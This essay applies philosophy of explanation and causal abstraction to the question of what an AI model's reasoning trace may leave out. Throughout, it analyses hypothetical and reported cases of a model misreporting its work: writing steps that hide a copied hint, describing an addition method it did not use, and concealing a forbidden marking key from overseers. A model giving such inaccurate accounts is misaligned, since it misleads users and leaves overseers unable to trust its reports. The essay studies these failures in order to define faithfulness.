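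Strevens imagines two guards whose thrown scimitars strike an intruder's heart at the same moment. On Mackie's theory, both throws are causes. Strevens removes unnecessary detail from the explanation, so it mentions only one scimitar and doesn't specify whose. He thinks this captures our reluctance to call either throw the cause. Copying the hint's answer and adding the sides are less alike than the two throws, so cohesion would presumably prevent merging them in this way and leave two complete explanations. A trace could then give either one. If the model really did add the sides correctly, leaving out the hint seems fairly harmless, because the model didn't need it.

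In other cases, removing detail can make something count as a cause when it wasn't one. The encyclopedia discusses a case in which Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's arrives. To avoid counting Suzy's throw as a cause, Strevens has to treat the two throws as different kinds of process, even if the rocks and their paths are nearly identical. The same problem would arise for a model that copies a total from one line of a prompt when a second line gives the same total.

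### Many small contributions

Some influences are too small to change the answer. When a sultan is poisoned, a heavy courtier's gravity slightly alters the paths of the poison molecules. Strevens leaves this out of the explanation because it affects only exactly how the sultan died, and the fact to be explained is that he died. Similarly, most words in a prompt probably change the model's probabilities only in the third or fourth decimal place and don't affect whether it answers 32.

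But small influences can add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program always picks the token with the highest score, and that "30" scores 5. The token "32" scores 6, with 4 points from the hint and 0.1 from each of twenty features of the prompt's wording. No single feature of the wording makes a difference to the answer, but if all twenty were removed, the model would answer 30.

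If we change one feature at a time, only the hint passes Woodward's test, but the others pass if we change them together or if the score is what we want to explain. Hitchcock and Woodward have a similar equation for the height of a plant, in which water and fertiliser each add their own amount. They think an explanation gets deeper as it includes more of the variables on which the outcome depends. A trace that met this standard could be very long. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that if good explanations are those that answer the most questions about what would have happened otherwise, accounts of the smallest details will always count as the best. Woodward has since replied, but his original test sets no limit on how much a trace should include.

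Salmon's model has the same problem. If the program draws tokens at random, each of the twenty features may slightly change the probability of 32, and the explanation must then include all of them. Since each feature can be present or absent, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and each could need its own group. The information-flow measure is better in one respect, because it covers the whole prompt at once and so captures the features' joint influence, but it doesn't identify the features.

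Strevens's procedure gives the most usable result. If no feature can lower the score, we can delete any nine of the twenty and still have more than 5 points. Since it doesn't matter which nine, we can replace the list with the statement that the wording added more than 1 point. A trace could then mention the hint and the fact that the prompt's general wording also favoured 32.

### Factors that only change a probability

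The hint makes 32 likely but doesn't guarantee it. Salmon and Railton both think this doesn't weaken the explanation, and that only the accuracy of the probabilities matters. On both views, the hint helps explain the occasional 30 as well as the usual 32.

Many people find it odd that the same facts could explain two incompatible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Woodward with the reply that statistical theories explain probabilities and not individual outcomes. On this view, the hint would explain why the model answers 32 in about nine runs out of ten, and we would need the random draw to explain any particular run. Salmon's condition that no further factor may change the probability supports this reply, because adding the seed of a pseudo-random generator changes the probability from 0.9 to either 1 or 0.

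The five statements included the draw because Strevens's 2007 paper assumes a deterministic world. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens argues in *Depth* that a probabilistic explanation is often better than a deterministic one, sometimes even when a deterministic process produced the outcome. A trace could then omit the draw and include the fact that the hint made 32 very likely.

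Unlike Salmon, Strevens also holds that the size of a probability or of a change in it affects how good the explanation is. A hint that raises the probability of 32 from 3% to 89% explains the answer well, but a turn of phrase that raises it only to 4% explains it badly. Most users wouldn't mind if a trace omitted the turn of phrase, but a developer whose model answers a million such questions might, because it would cause about 10,000 more wrong answers.

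## Which low-level operations a trace may omit

Matrix multiplications pass Woodward's test of relevance, though hardly any reader wants to see them in a trace. Strevens's procedure replaces them with a more abstract description of what the model did. Philosophers disagree about whether this improves an explanation or only shortens it. If it improves the explanation, a trace can omit low-level operations without loss; otherwise, omitting them makes the trace more convenient but somewhat less complete.

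### Pegs, pigeons and boiling water

Bradley, in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, collects the best-known examples in favour of leaving details out, though he disputes the conclusion usually drawn from them. In Hilary Putnam's example, a square peg with one-inch sides won't go through a round hole one inch across. The shapes explain why. Describing every molecule in the peg seems to add nothing, because a peg made of other molecules wouldn't have gone through either.

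In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. Saying it pecked because the card was scarlet wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a crimson one, while saying it pecked because the card was coloured wrongly suggests that it would have pecked at a green one. Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include what the effect required and no more. Here the proportional cause is that the card was red.

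Suppose a model answers 32 after copying the false hint. The explanation "because the network's internal numbers had exactly these values" is too specific, like "scarlet", since slightly different values would have led to the same answer. "Because the prompt contained some text" is too general, like "coloured". "Because the prompt gave the total as 32" seems about right.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit discuss a sealed glass that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule hit the glass hard enough to crack it, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the boiling a program explanation. The boiling doesn't push on the glass in addition to the molecules. Similarly, "the model squared 12" describes a feature of the whole computation, not an event in addition to the multiplications. That feature ensured the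 result would be 144, even if many of the individual numbers had been slightly different.

### The case for keeping the details

Bradley thinks that adding information always improves an explanation. He accounts for the examples by dividing an explanation into a basis, which describes the particular circumstances, and a link, which connects such circumstances to the outcome. In another of Jackson and Pettit's examples, Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been annoyed whoever had coughed. On Bradley's account, the best explanation is:

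- Basis: Bob coughed.
- Link: if anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed.

Omitting Bob's name makes the link more informative, because it then covers every possible cough, but makes the basis less informative. So leaving out a detail can add information, but only in the "if" part of a conditional. For the answer 32, the link would be that if the prompt gives any total for the three sides, the model copies it. The basis would contain the wording of the hint and, ideally, every number in the network.

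Bradley also points out that some of the examples make an unfair comparison. "Molecule A hit the glass hard" gives no information about the other molecules, so it isn't a more detailed version of "the water was boiling". A fair comparison would have to use a description of enough molecules to imply that the water was boiling. Similarly, a trace containing only one multiplication would explain less than "the model squared 12", but this doesn't show that a complete list of the multiplications would explain less.

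He also answers Yablo, arguing that an explanation can include the detail if it contrasts it with the right alternative. It is wrong to say that the pigeon pecked because the card was scarlet rather than maroon, but right to say that it pecked because the card was scarlet rather than turquoise. Similarly, we could say that the model answered 32 because its internal numbers had these values rather than those they would have had without the hint.

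Bradley imagines an Ancient Greek who asks why Socrates died. She learns that he drank poison, then that it was hemlock, then that hemlock contains coniine, which paralyses muscles by blocking certain receptors, and she keeps asking until the answers reach fundamental physics. Bradley thinks each answer improves on the one before. He even accepts that the explanation would improve if it added that Socrates held the cup in his left hand, since someone might believe that a god gives the antidote to anyone who drinks with the right. He says we may find this addition absurd because we have limited time and because conversation has rules against saying too much.

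This goes too far. The example shows that someone with a strange belief might need the information, not that the hand had anything to do with the death. By the same standard, a remark about the colour of the ink would make a trace more complete. But the distinction between basis and link is useful, and it shows that the peg and the pigeon are weaker evidence against including detail than they first appear.

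Philosophers who explain things by describing mechanisms have a different reason for wanting detail. Bradley quotes Lindley Darden's warning that an account of a mechanism may hide gaps behind filler terms that "give the illusion that the explanation is complete". In a reasoning trace, "I worked out the hypotenuse" could be a filler term. Carl Craver and David Kaplan, who also favour mechanisms, defend the more careful claim that more *relevant* details are better.

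Hitchcock and Woodward show how relevant detail can improve an explanation. Galileo's law relates the time an object takes to fall to the height it falls from, but it doesn't hold on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they still hold when those change. A description can also be too coarse. The total amount of water a plant receives doesn't determine its height, because a flood on the last day of the growing season won't make it much taller. Separate variables for the water received each week predict the height better.

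### Where the two sides disagree

Suppose we want to explain why the model answered 32 rather than 30, the answer it would have given without the hint. We can call a detail relevant if changing it, alone or together with others, would have changed the answer to 30. Much of the disagreement then disappears. Those who ask for proportional causes and those who ask for more relevant details can agree to leave out the exact value of each internal number, as long as nearby values would also have led to 32. Only someone with Bradley's view would still want those values in the basis.

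Philosophers still disagree about how much of the mechanism to include. Suppose one component of the network finds totals in a prompt and passes them on, and the model would have answered 30 instead of 32 if researchers had disabled it. This component is relevant by our definition. If adding relevant details always improves an explanation, then "the prompt gave the total as 32 and the model copied it" would be better if it mentioned the component. On Jackson and Pettit's view, the shorter explanation has an advantage that the longer one may lack, because it would also apply to a model that copies totals with different components.

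Each view seems right about a different question. A user who wants to know why the answer was 32 doesn't need to know about the component, but a developer who wants to know how the model copies totals does. Yablo's demand is about how finely to describe each cause, and Craver and Kaplan's is about how many of the relevant causes to describe. A trace could therefore satisfy both by giving every relevant step at the coarsest level that still made a difference. We would then need a way to check that a coarse description is true of a complicated network.

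### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a mathematical test for this. It describes both the network and the simpler account as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the others. To intervene on a variable, we replace its mechanism with a fixed value.

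Let D be the detailed model and S the simple one. An alignment between them has two parts:

- It sorts the variables of D into separate groups, one for each variable of S, plus a leftover group that S ignores.
- For each variable of S, it includes a map that converts the values in the corresponding group into a value of that variable.

Together, these maps give a function τ, which translates a state of D into a state of S, and a function ω, which translates interventions on D into interventions on S. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention i that ω translates,

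τ(Solve(Dᵢ)) = Solve(S_ω(i))

where Solve stands for the values that a model's variables settle on. So we must get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the simple model.

Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They connect merging values with Yablo's pigeon. We may merge scarlet and crimson into red because the pigeon responds to both the same way, and the equation would fail if it didn't.

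### A map for the squaring step

Step 4 of the triangle trace contains the claim that 12² is 144. To see what would make this claim true of a network, imagine one that squares a leg with tens digit m and units digit n in three parts:

p₁ = (10m)², p₂ = 2 × 10m × n, p₃ = n²

For 12, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 100, 40 and 4. The network computes the square of the hypotenuse as z = 25 + p₁ + p₂ + p₃. It also stores a number k for the colour of the ink, which affects nothing else here. The simple model has a leg B, its square Q = B², and the total Z = 25 + Q. We can align this model with the network.

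| Simple model | Detailed model | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Leg B | b | B = b |
| Square Q | p₁, p₂, p₃ | Q = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ |
| Total Z | z | Z = z |
| (ignored) | k | none |

Suppose we may intervene on the square only by fixing all three parts at once. We can take the parts from a run with a leg of 9, which are 0, 0 and 81, and put them into the run with a leg of 12. The network then computes 25 + 81 = 106. In the simple model, we set Q to 81 and also get 106. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, because it gives part of a computation the values it would have had for another input. Here the network and the simple model agree for any values we put in, so the simple model is an abstraction of the network.

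Barez and colleagues can therefore call a trace faithful even if it doesn't describe every operation. The statement "12² = 144" is correct even though it corresponds to three numbers in this network and leaves out a fourth. In a real network, the corresponding group might contain millions of numbers. Someone also has to translate the trace's sentences into variables and mechanisms, and Barez and colleagues list some practical obstacles to testing these. Most current methods analyse one token at a time, while a step of reasoning covers many, and an intervention meant for one step may also disturb others.

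We can now apply this test to each of the six things a trace may omit.

- The matrix multiplications. A trace can merge those that carry out a step and drop those that have no effect on it.
- The recalled fact. A network that looked up 144 in one go would fit the same simple model, so "12² = 144" is correct either way. "I worked out 12²" makes a further claim, which needs a finer model. If we forced p₁ to be 0, the network above would get 69 instead of 169, but a network that looks up its squares would have no such part to change.
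- Pythagoras' theorem. In the simple model, it is the mechanism that connects the legs to the hypotenuse. A trace may omit it by merging the steps between them. If the network only recognised 5, 12 and 13 as a familiar set of sides, a trace that cited the theorem would be wrong, because the network wouldn't follow it for less familiar legs.
- The hint. Suppose we replace the hypotenuse of 13 inside the network with 20, taken from a triangle with legs of 12 and 16. According to step 6 of the trace, the model adds the sides, so it should now answer 37. A network that copies whatever total the prompt gives would still answer 32, so the trace fails. It would also fail if the hint gave the correct total of 30, because the network would then answer 30 instead of 37.
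- The training history. Training produced the mechanisms, and a causal model takes its mechanisms as given.
- The random draw. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory, so we would have to treat the random number as a further input.

The definition determines when an omission makes an account false, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of detail. A model that contains only the prompt and the answer is an abstraction of any network that gives that answer to that prompt. Geiger and colleagues use such two-variable models to describe tests of a network's behaviour alone. The trace "32" therefore passes the abstraction test as well as the information-flow test, so Barez and colleagues still need their separate requirement that a trace disclose the critical causes.

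We also can't expect exact agreement from a real network. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, in which researchers choose a measure of error and average it over many interventions. One of their examples is a simple model that adds only multiples of ten. If we round both the inputs and the true sum down to the nearest ten, the model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits carry. For 36 and 59, it gives 80, but the true sum of 95 rounds down to 90. The last digits carry in 45 of their 100 possible pairs, so the average error is 4.5. The theory doesn't determine how large an error is acceptable, which again depends on what the explanation is for.

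### Maps that fit anything

Another serious problem is that the definition puts hardly any limit on the maps. Imagine a second network that stores the leg unchanged as s and does all its arithmetic in the last step, where it computes z = 25 + s². We could claim that this network has already squared the leg when it stores s, and use the map Q = s² to support the claim. For a leg of 12, the map turns the stored 12 into 144. If we replace the stored 12 with 9, the map gives 81, and both models compute 106. The test succeeds for every leg, even though the squaring at that step is done by our map and not by the network.

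Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. With unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any neural network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be counted, as finite strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always lead to different numbers in every layer of the network, so no information about the input is lost.
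3. In every layer, some setting of the numbers would produce any given output.
4. The network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second assumption lets a map recover the whole input from any layer and compute from it whatever the algorithm would have computed. The third ensures that when we intervene, there are numbers that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The theorem covers the kind of intervention researchers normally use, in which the values could arise from actual inputs, as in the example above.

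Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the fifth assumption isn't needed in practice. One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appeared. The researchers tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models, and measured how often the model's output after an interchange intervention matched the algorithm's prediction. Only the two larger sizes learned the task, but with flexible maps the match was perfect for all four sizes even before training, when their parameters were random.

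This would make causal abstraction unusable as a definition of faithfulness if we had to allow every map. One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and add a network's numbers but not square them. This rule separates the two squaring networks correctly, because it allows the map p₁ + p₂ + p₃ but not the map s². It also did better in the experiments. For the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and the match roughly tracked the model's own accuracy. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear maps here but can't formally justify the preference.

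We can also test a map on cases it wasn't fitted to. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as extremely overfitted, meaning that they memorise their cases and capture nothing general. When they tested their flexible maps on names that weren't in the fitting data, the match was poor. This suggests that new cases can expose memorising, but the same maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the cases have to differ enough from the fitting data.

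Another option is to report how complicated a map had to be. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which suggests the network was taking over work the map had done. Researchers who train small programs to read information out of networks have long faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and haven't agreed how to settle it.

These replies make the test usable, but they require a choice about which maps to allow. Anyone who calls a trace a correct abstraction of a model's computation should state that choice and explain how they tested the maps on new cases. Barez and colleagues define faithfulness without restricting the maps, so a very flexible map could make almost any tidy trace count as faithful.

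### Adding 36 and 59

A study of how a language model adds shows that it can be hard to tell a simplified account from a false one. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found parallel routes inside the network. One estimated the size of the sum, using components that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while another worked out the last digit exactly. Together, these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which one adds 6 and 9, writes down 5 and carries the 1.

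Barez and colleagues classify this as a latent shortcut, and they call a trace that leaves one out "lossy, not false". They distinguish this from two other ways a trace can fail. A trace is "actively misleading" if it rationalises an answer that came from a bias in the prompt. It is "partially useful" if it contains an error that the model silently corrects, as when it gives the hypotenuse as 16 and then uses 13 for the perimeter.

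This verdict is too generous to what the model wrote about 36 + 59. "I estimated the sum and worked out the last digit" would have omitted a great deal but been true. The model instead described the school method of carrying a 1, and the study found no such step. We can treat the two descriptions as rival simple models and compare their predictions. Suppose researchers take the activity in the last-digit route from the run for 36 + 50 and put it into the run for 36 + 59. If the model added the digits and carried, the last digits would now be 6 and 0, nothing would be carried, and the answer would be 86. If it combined an estimate of about 95 with a last digit of 6, the answer would be 96. The school method is therefore not a coarser version of what happened, because it implies something different about the network.

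The false description could also mislead a reader in practice. The school method works for numbers of any length, so a reader who thinks the model uses it will expect the model to add two twenty-digit numbers reliably. A mixture of estimates and remembered combinations gives much less reason to expect this. Hitchcock and Woodward would say that the school method is a generalisation that holds over a much wider range of changes.

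But the model gave this description afterwards, in reply to a question. It had produced 95 without writing any steps, so there was no reasoning trace to be lossy or false. The case shows that a model's later account of its arithmetic can be wrong, but it doesn't settle whether a trace written before the answer would be wrong too. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and then uses that line to work out the tens, the carrying takes place in the text. The network may still use shortcuts to find that 6 + 9 is 15, and a trace that omits them would be lossy but not false.

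The same verdict applies when a model finds the square root of 144 by both recalling the answer and calculating it. A trace that reports only the calculation leaves out the recall, but the calculation it reports did happen. Researchers can tell whether a trace has omitted a route or invented one only by looking inside the network, because the text may be the same in both cases. Barez and colleagues also make this point, listing latent shortcuts as the only failure in their table that nobody can detect from the outside.

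### Omission and idealization

Someone might defend the school method as a deliberate simplification. Scientists often use descriptions they know to be false, such as frictionless planes and molecules that take up no space. Philosophers call these idealizations. A trace that describes a network's many parallel operations as a single step-by-step calculation idealizes them. Leaving out the matrix multiplications is only an omission, because it doesn't describe them incorrectly.

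Strevens argues in *Depth* that an idealization can be part of an excellent explanation if what it gets wrong made no difference to the outcome. A standard explanation of why the pressure of a gas rises when we compress it assumes that the molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but the collisions don't affect the relation between pressure and volume. On Strevens's view, readers who know how to interpret the false assumption learn this from it.

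Methods for explaining AI systems often produce a simple model that doesn't match the system exactly, and critics object that such explanations are misleading. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher replies that idealized models in science help people understand their targets even though they don't match them exactly either. Barez and colleagues draw on his argument when they allow a faithful trace to serve as an "idealised causal model of the underlying computation".

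The argument supports many ordinary simplifications in a trace. If a network computes 25 and 144 at the same moment, a trace that presents them one after the other is strictly false, but the order didn't affect the answer, and few readers would draw a wrong conclusion from it. The argument doesn't justify the carried 1, because the question was how the model had added the numbers, and an idealization can't explain the method if it gets the method wrong. It also doesn't justify "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", because that line conceals the hint that led the model to answer 32 instead of 30.

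Idealization is also less safe in traces than in science, because readers of a trace aren't told which sentences are simplified. A physics student learns that frictionless planes don't exist and can look up what happens when friction matters. A developer could partly fix this problem by testing which kinds of step in a model's traces correspond to its computation and publishing the results. Without that information, it is safer for a trace to omit low-level operations than to replace them with a more familiar method.

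## What the reader already knows, and whether a trace has a reader

What an explanation can simplify or leave out often depends on what its audience already knows. Pragmatic theories of explanation start from the audience, but a model may write its reasoning trace without addressing anyone. The other accounts don't raise this problem.

### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Each why-question has three parts:

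Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

The topic Pₖ is the fact someone asks about, such as the fact that the model answered 32. The contrast class X contains the topic and its alternatives, such as answering 30 or 17. The relevance relation R determines what kind of fact counts as an answer.

The words of a question seldom settle all three parts, so context has to settle the rest. Someone who asks why the answer is 30 may want to know what led the model to it or what makes it correct. A hint in the prompt could answer the first question, and Pythagoras' theorem could answer the second.

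*The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) examines how van Fraassen uses context to solve two old problems. One is that some why-questions should be rejected, not answered. If the model answered 32, for example, nobody can explain why it answered 30. The other is asymmetry. We can calculate the height of a flagpole from its shadow as easily as the shadow from the height, but only the height seems to explain the shadow.

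Van Fraassen tells a story to show that context can reverse this. A guest on a terrace asks why a nearby tower has to cast such a long shadow. His host answers that he built the tower in memory of a queen and made it as many feet high as her age would have been that year. A housemaid later tells the guest that the host had killed a servant he loved and built the tower at the site of the killing, high enough for its shadow to reach the terrace where he had first declared his love. In her account, the shadow explains the height.

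One could object that the host's wish for the shadow explains the tower's height, and that the wish came before the tower. The two accounts then differ about what happened, and context doesn't reverse the direction of explanation. Similarly, whether a trace's steps or its answer came first doesn't depend on who is asking. The steps normally help to explain the answer, but if a model settled on 32 first and then wrote steps to fit, the early choice explains the steps.

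### What limits relevance

Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen places no restriction on R. We can therefore define R to link any true statement to the topic. If the prompt describes a blue triangle, for example, we can define R so that the colour counts as relevant to why the model answered 32. They argue that van Fraassen must either accept that "anything goes" or restrict R. Restricting R would commit him to the view, which he rejects, that theories have an objective merit beyond agreeing with what we observe.

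A defender can reply that accepted science restricts which relations can be used, since nobody who accepts it would use one that makes the colour relevant. This works in practice, but then our knowledge of causes determines what counts as relevant, which the theory said context would do.

A better reply keeps the role of context but holds the explanatory relation constant. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard discuss N. R. Hanson's example of a fatal road accident. A physician attributes the death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen thought the example showed that explanations have no common core. Harding and her colleagues reply that all four cite parts of a single causal model, and that context determines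 only which part each should cite.

On this view, the reader's interests can determine which influences on an answer a trace should mention, but they can't change what influenced the answer. If a model didn't add two numbers by carrying the 1, a trace that describes carrying the 1 is inaccurate even if readers find it satisfying.

### Lewis, Grice and shared background

Lewis concludes that "There is no special subject: pragmatics of explanation." He says explaining can go wrong in the same ways as informing someone about any large structure, such as Melbourne's rail and tram network. He also holds that a good explanation should show that the event was probable, or that familiar processes produced it, only if this is true and the recipient wants to know.

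The philosopher Paul Grice described the ordinary rules that apply here. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. Lewis notes that if someone asks you what's going on, you needn't mention that you are digesting your dinner. He also says that "we have lungs because they keep us alive" can explain why we have lungs, because speaker and listener both assume that some process produces organs that sustain life. The speaker needn't know what that process is.

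Listeners use the maxim too. They fill gaps with what they already believe and assume that the explanation contains anything else they need. A mathematician who reads "the third side is 13 cm" will supply Pythagoras' theorem. Someone who reads "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" will also fill a gap, by wrongly assuming that the model added the sides.

So a trace may omit a background fact if its readers will supply it correctly. If the reader is a mathematician, the trace may leave out the theorem and the fact that 12 squared is 144, but not how the model used them. The mathematician may assume that the model applied the theorem when it actually recognised 5, 12 and 13 as a familiar set of sides.

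### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, define explanation relative to what the recipient knows. In an example they take from Peter Gärdenfors, someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A person who already knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear that he worked with it, while a person who knows where he worked needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer.

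Suppose first that the recipient knows the causal model but is unsure of the circumstances. Let K be the set of circumstances the recipient considers possible. Then X = x is an explanation of a fact φ relative to K if it meets four conditions:

- EX1. φ is true in every member of K.
- EX2. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in every member of K in which X = x is true.
- EX3. No smaller part of X = x meets EX2.
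- EX4. X = x is false in at least one member of K and true in at least one.

A sufficient cause of φ is, roughly, one whose change would have prevented φ, at least if we also set certain other variables to suitable values. So if two arsonists each drop a match and either match alone would burn down the forest, each match counts as a cause.

If the recipient is also unsure of the causal model, each member of K pairs a model with a set of circumstances. An explanation then has two parts, (ψ, X = x), where ψ is information about how the causes work.

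To apply this to the triangle, suppose that a mathematician and a pupil both know that the model answered 32. The prompt may have contained the false hint (H = 1), or the model may have recalled the wrong square for 12 (S = 200). The mathematician knows that either would have been enough:

answer = 32 if H = 1 or S = 200; otherwise answer = 30

For her, K has three members: the hint alone, the wrong square alone, and both together. S = 200 causes the answer in the two members where it is true and is false in the third, so it meets all four conditions. "The model recalled 12 squared as 200" is enough for her. She can work out how that leads to 32.

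The pupil doesn't know how the third side depends on the squares of the other two. As far as he knows, recalling 200 could have led to some other total, so S = 200 by itself fails EX2. He also needs ψ, the information that the model adds the squares of the legs, takes the square root and then adds the three sides. The trace may therefore omit the theorem for the mathematician but not for the pupil. If the model copied the hint instead, and both readers know that it copies such totals, the trace must mention the hint but may omit the theorem for both of them.

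H = 1 also meets the four conditions for the mathematician, even if the prompt contained no hint, because the definition covers possible explanations. Halpern and Pearl say we can also require the explanation to be true. A standard for traces would have to include this requirement.

EX4 excludes the matrix multiplications because every reader knows that they ran. They would explain very little even to a reader who slightly doubted it. Halpern and Pearl make the same point about oxygen and a forest fire. They define a cause's explanatory power as the probability, judged before anyone knew the outcome, that the cause would produce it. Suppose a reader would have expected the model to answer 32 on 89% of prompts with the hint but on only 4% of prompts in general. The explanatory power is then at most 0.89 for the hint and at most 0.04 for the multiplications.

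Halpern and Pearl also warn that people can make an inexplicable event seem explicable by attributing it to an unknown cause, such as a god. A trace that attributes a wrong total to "a slip" may likewise name an unknown cause without explaining the error.

EX4 gives the wrong result when a reader knows a fact but doesn't know that it mattered. A user who typed the false hint herself knows it is in the prompt, so EX4 rules it out as an explanation, yet she needs to read "because you gave the total as 32". Harding and colleagues make this objection using the example of a man who knows that a burnt house had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but not which of these causes fires. The best answer may cite the roof, even though he already knew about it.

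### The communication-first account

Harding and her colleagues propose to derive such conditions from the way people communicate. Their model adapts the rational speech act framework, a mathematical version of Grice's ideas. The listener assigns prior probabilities to several possible causal situations w and must choose an action a, which earns a reward R(a, w) that depends on the true situation. The message "φ because X = x" is true in a situation if X = x is a cause of φ there.

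A literal listener rules out the situations in which the message m is false, keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, and tends to choose the action with the best expected reward. The speaker works out how useful each message would be to this listener:

U(m, w) = Σ π(a | m) R(a, w)

Here π(a | m) is the probability that the literal listener chooses action a after hearing m. The speaker favours messages with a high value of U(m, w) − Cost(m), where the cost covers the effort of producing and understanding the message. A pragmatic listener then takes into account that the speaker chose this message over others:

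P(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × P(speaker chooses m | w)

The goodness of an explanation is the reward this listener can expect after hearing it minus the reward she could have expected without it, and it can be negative.

The account implies that leaving out a cause can be informative. In one of its examples, Bob is late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob also forgot Charlie's birthday last week. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she says it is because Bob was late. Bob already knew that his lateness was one cause, but he can now infer that the forgotten birthday wasn't another, since Alice would have mentioned it.

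Here is a version for the triangle. A prompt gives the correct total of 30, and the model answers 30. A teacher who can see that line must decide whether to trust the model with the next triangle, where the prompt won't give a total. She thinks two cases equally likely:

1. The model found that the third side was 13 cm and added the sides.
2. The model found that the third side was 13 cm, matched the three sides to the line in the prompt and copied the total.

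She scores 1 if she trusts the model in case 1 or distrusts it in case 2, and −1 otherwise. With no explanation, she can only guess, so her average score is 0.

"Because I found that the third side was 13 cm" cites a cause in both cases, while "because the prompt gave the total" cites a cause only in case 2. A helpful speaker would therefore mention the prompt in case 2, so when the trace mentions only the third side, the teacher infers case 1 and trusts the model. If she is right, the explanation has a goodness of 1. If the model copied the total, the explanation has a goodness of −1, and she would have been better off without it even though every word of the trace is true.

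The account also predicts which of several causes people will cite. When the speaker doesn't know the listener's decision, we imagine a listener who changes one factor, hoping to change the outcome in randomly drawn circumstances. Suppose 5% of prompts contain a false total, the model is inclined to trust such totals on 90% of runs, and it answers 32 only when both conditions hold. Changing whether the prompt contains the total changes the answer 90% of the time, while changing the model's inclination does so only 5% of the time, so the better explanation cites the false total. If either factor alone were enough, the figures would be 10% and 95%, and the better explanation would cite the more common factor, the model's inclination.

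Harding and her colleagues report no new experiment, but these predictions agree with earlier studies of everyday causal judgement. When an outcome needed two causes, people tend to cite the unusual one, and when either was enough, they tend to cite the usual one. Listeners can also infer how the causes combine from the one someone cites. The studies don't show that readers treat a model's trace in the same way, though it would be surprising if they never did.

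A more serious limitation is that the listener in this model already knows which factors might matter and is unsure only how they are related. A reader who has never seen the hint doesn't know that it might matter. Harding and her colleagues leave for future work explanations that introduce a new factor.

### Three readers of one trace

Two explanations can rule out equally many possibilities but differ in usefulness. If a man with a thatched roof asks why a neighbour's house burned down, telling him about the thatch helps him decide whether to replace his roof, while telling him about the drought doesn't. A trace can likewise be more useful to some readers than to others when they have different decisions to make.

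Three people might read the trace that ends in 32. The user has to decide whether to rely on the answer. The developer is looking for a fault to repair. The overseer is checking for misconduct, such as using material that the model had instructions to ignore.

| Possible omission | User | Developer | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hint | Needed | Needed, with the conditions under which the model copies totals | Needed, even if it didn't change the answer |
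| Pythagoras' theorem | Needed only by a user who doesn't know it | Needed if the fault lies in the method | Not needed |
| Recall of 144 | Not needed if correct | Needed if the model recalled a wrong number | Not needed |
| Matrix multiplications | Not needed | Needed only for a faulty component | Not needed |
| Training history | Not needed | Needed if training rewarded copying | Needed only to find who or what encouraged the misconduct |
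| Random draw | Not needed | Needed to repeat the run | Its probability helps to show whether this was a rare lapse |

The overseer's needs differ most from the others'. Suppose the model took the total from a marking key it had been told not to open, and the key was correct. A user who wants only this perimeter loses nothing if the trace omits the key, but the overseer needs to know about it. The overseer would need to know even if the model had read the key and then worked out the answer independently. In that case the key would not be a cause of the answer, so an explanation of the answer would not include it. A trace can therefore fully explain the answer and still omit what the overseer needs to know about the model's conduct.

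Harding and colleagues allow for a speaker who is unsure what the listener will have to decide. The speaker weights each possible decision and adds up the weighted rewards. Suppose mentioning the key lowers every reader's reward by 0.1, because it takes time and attention, and only one reader in a hundred is an overseer. If the information is worth 1 to the overseer and nothing to the rest, its average value is 0.01, so the trace should omit it. If undetected cheating would do a hundred times as much harm, the average value is 1, and the trace should include it. Somebody therefore has to judge how much is at stake for each kind of reader, as well as how common each kind is.

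### Convenient omissions

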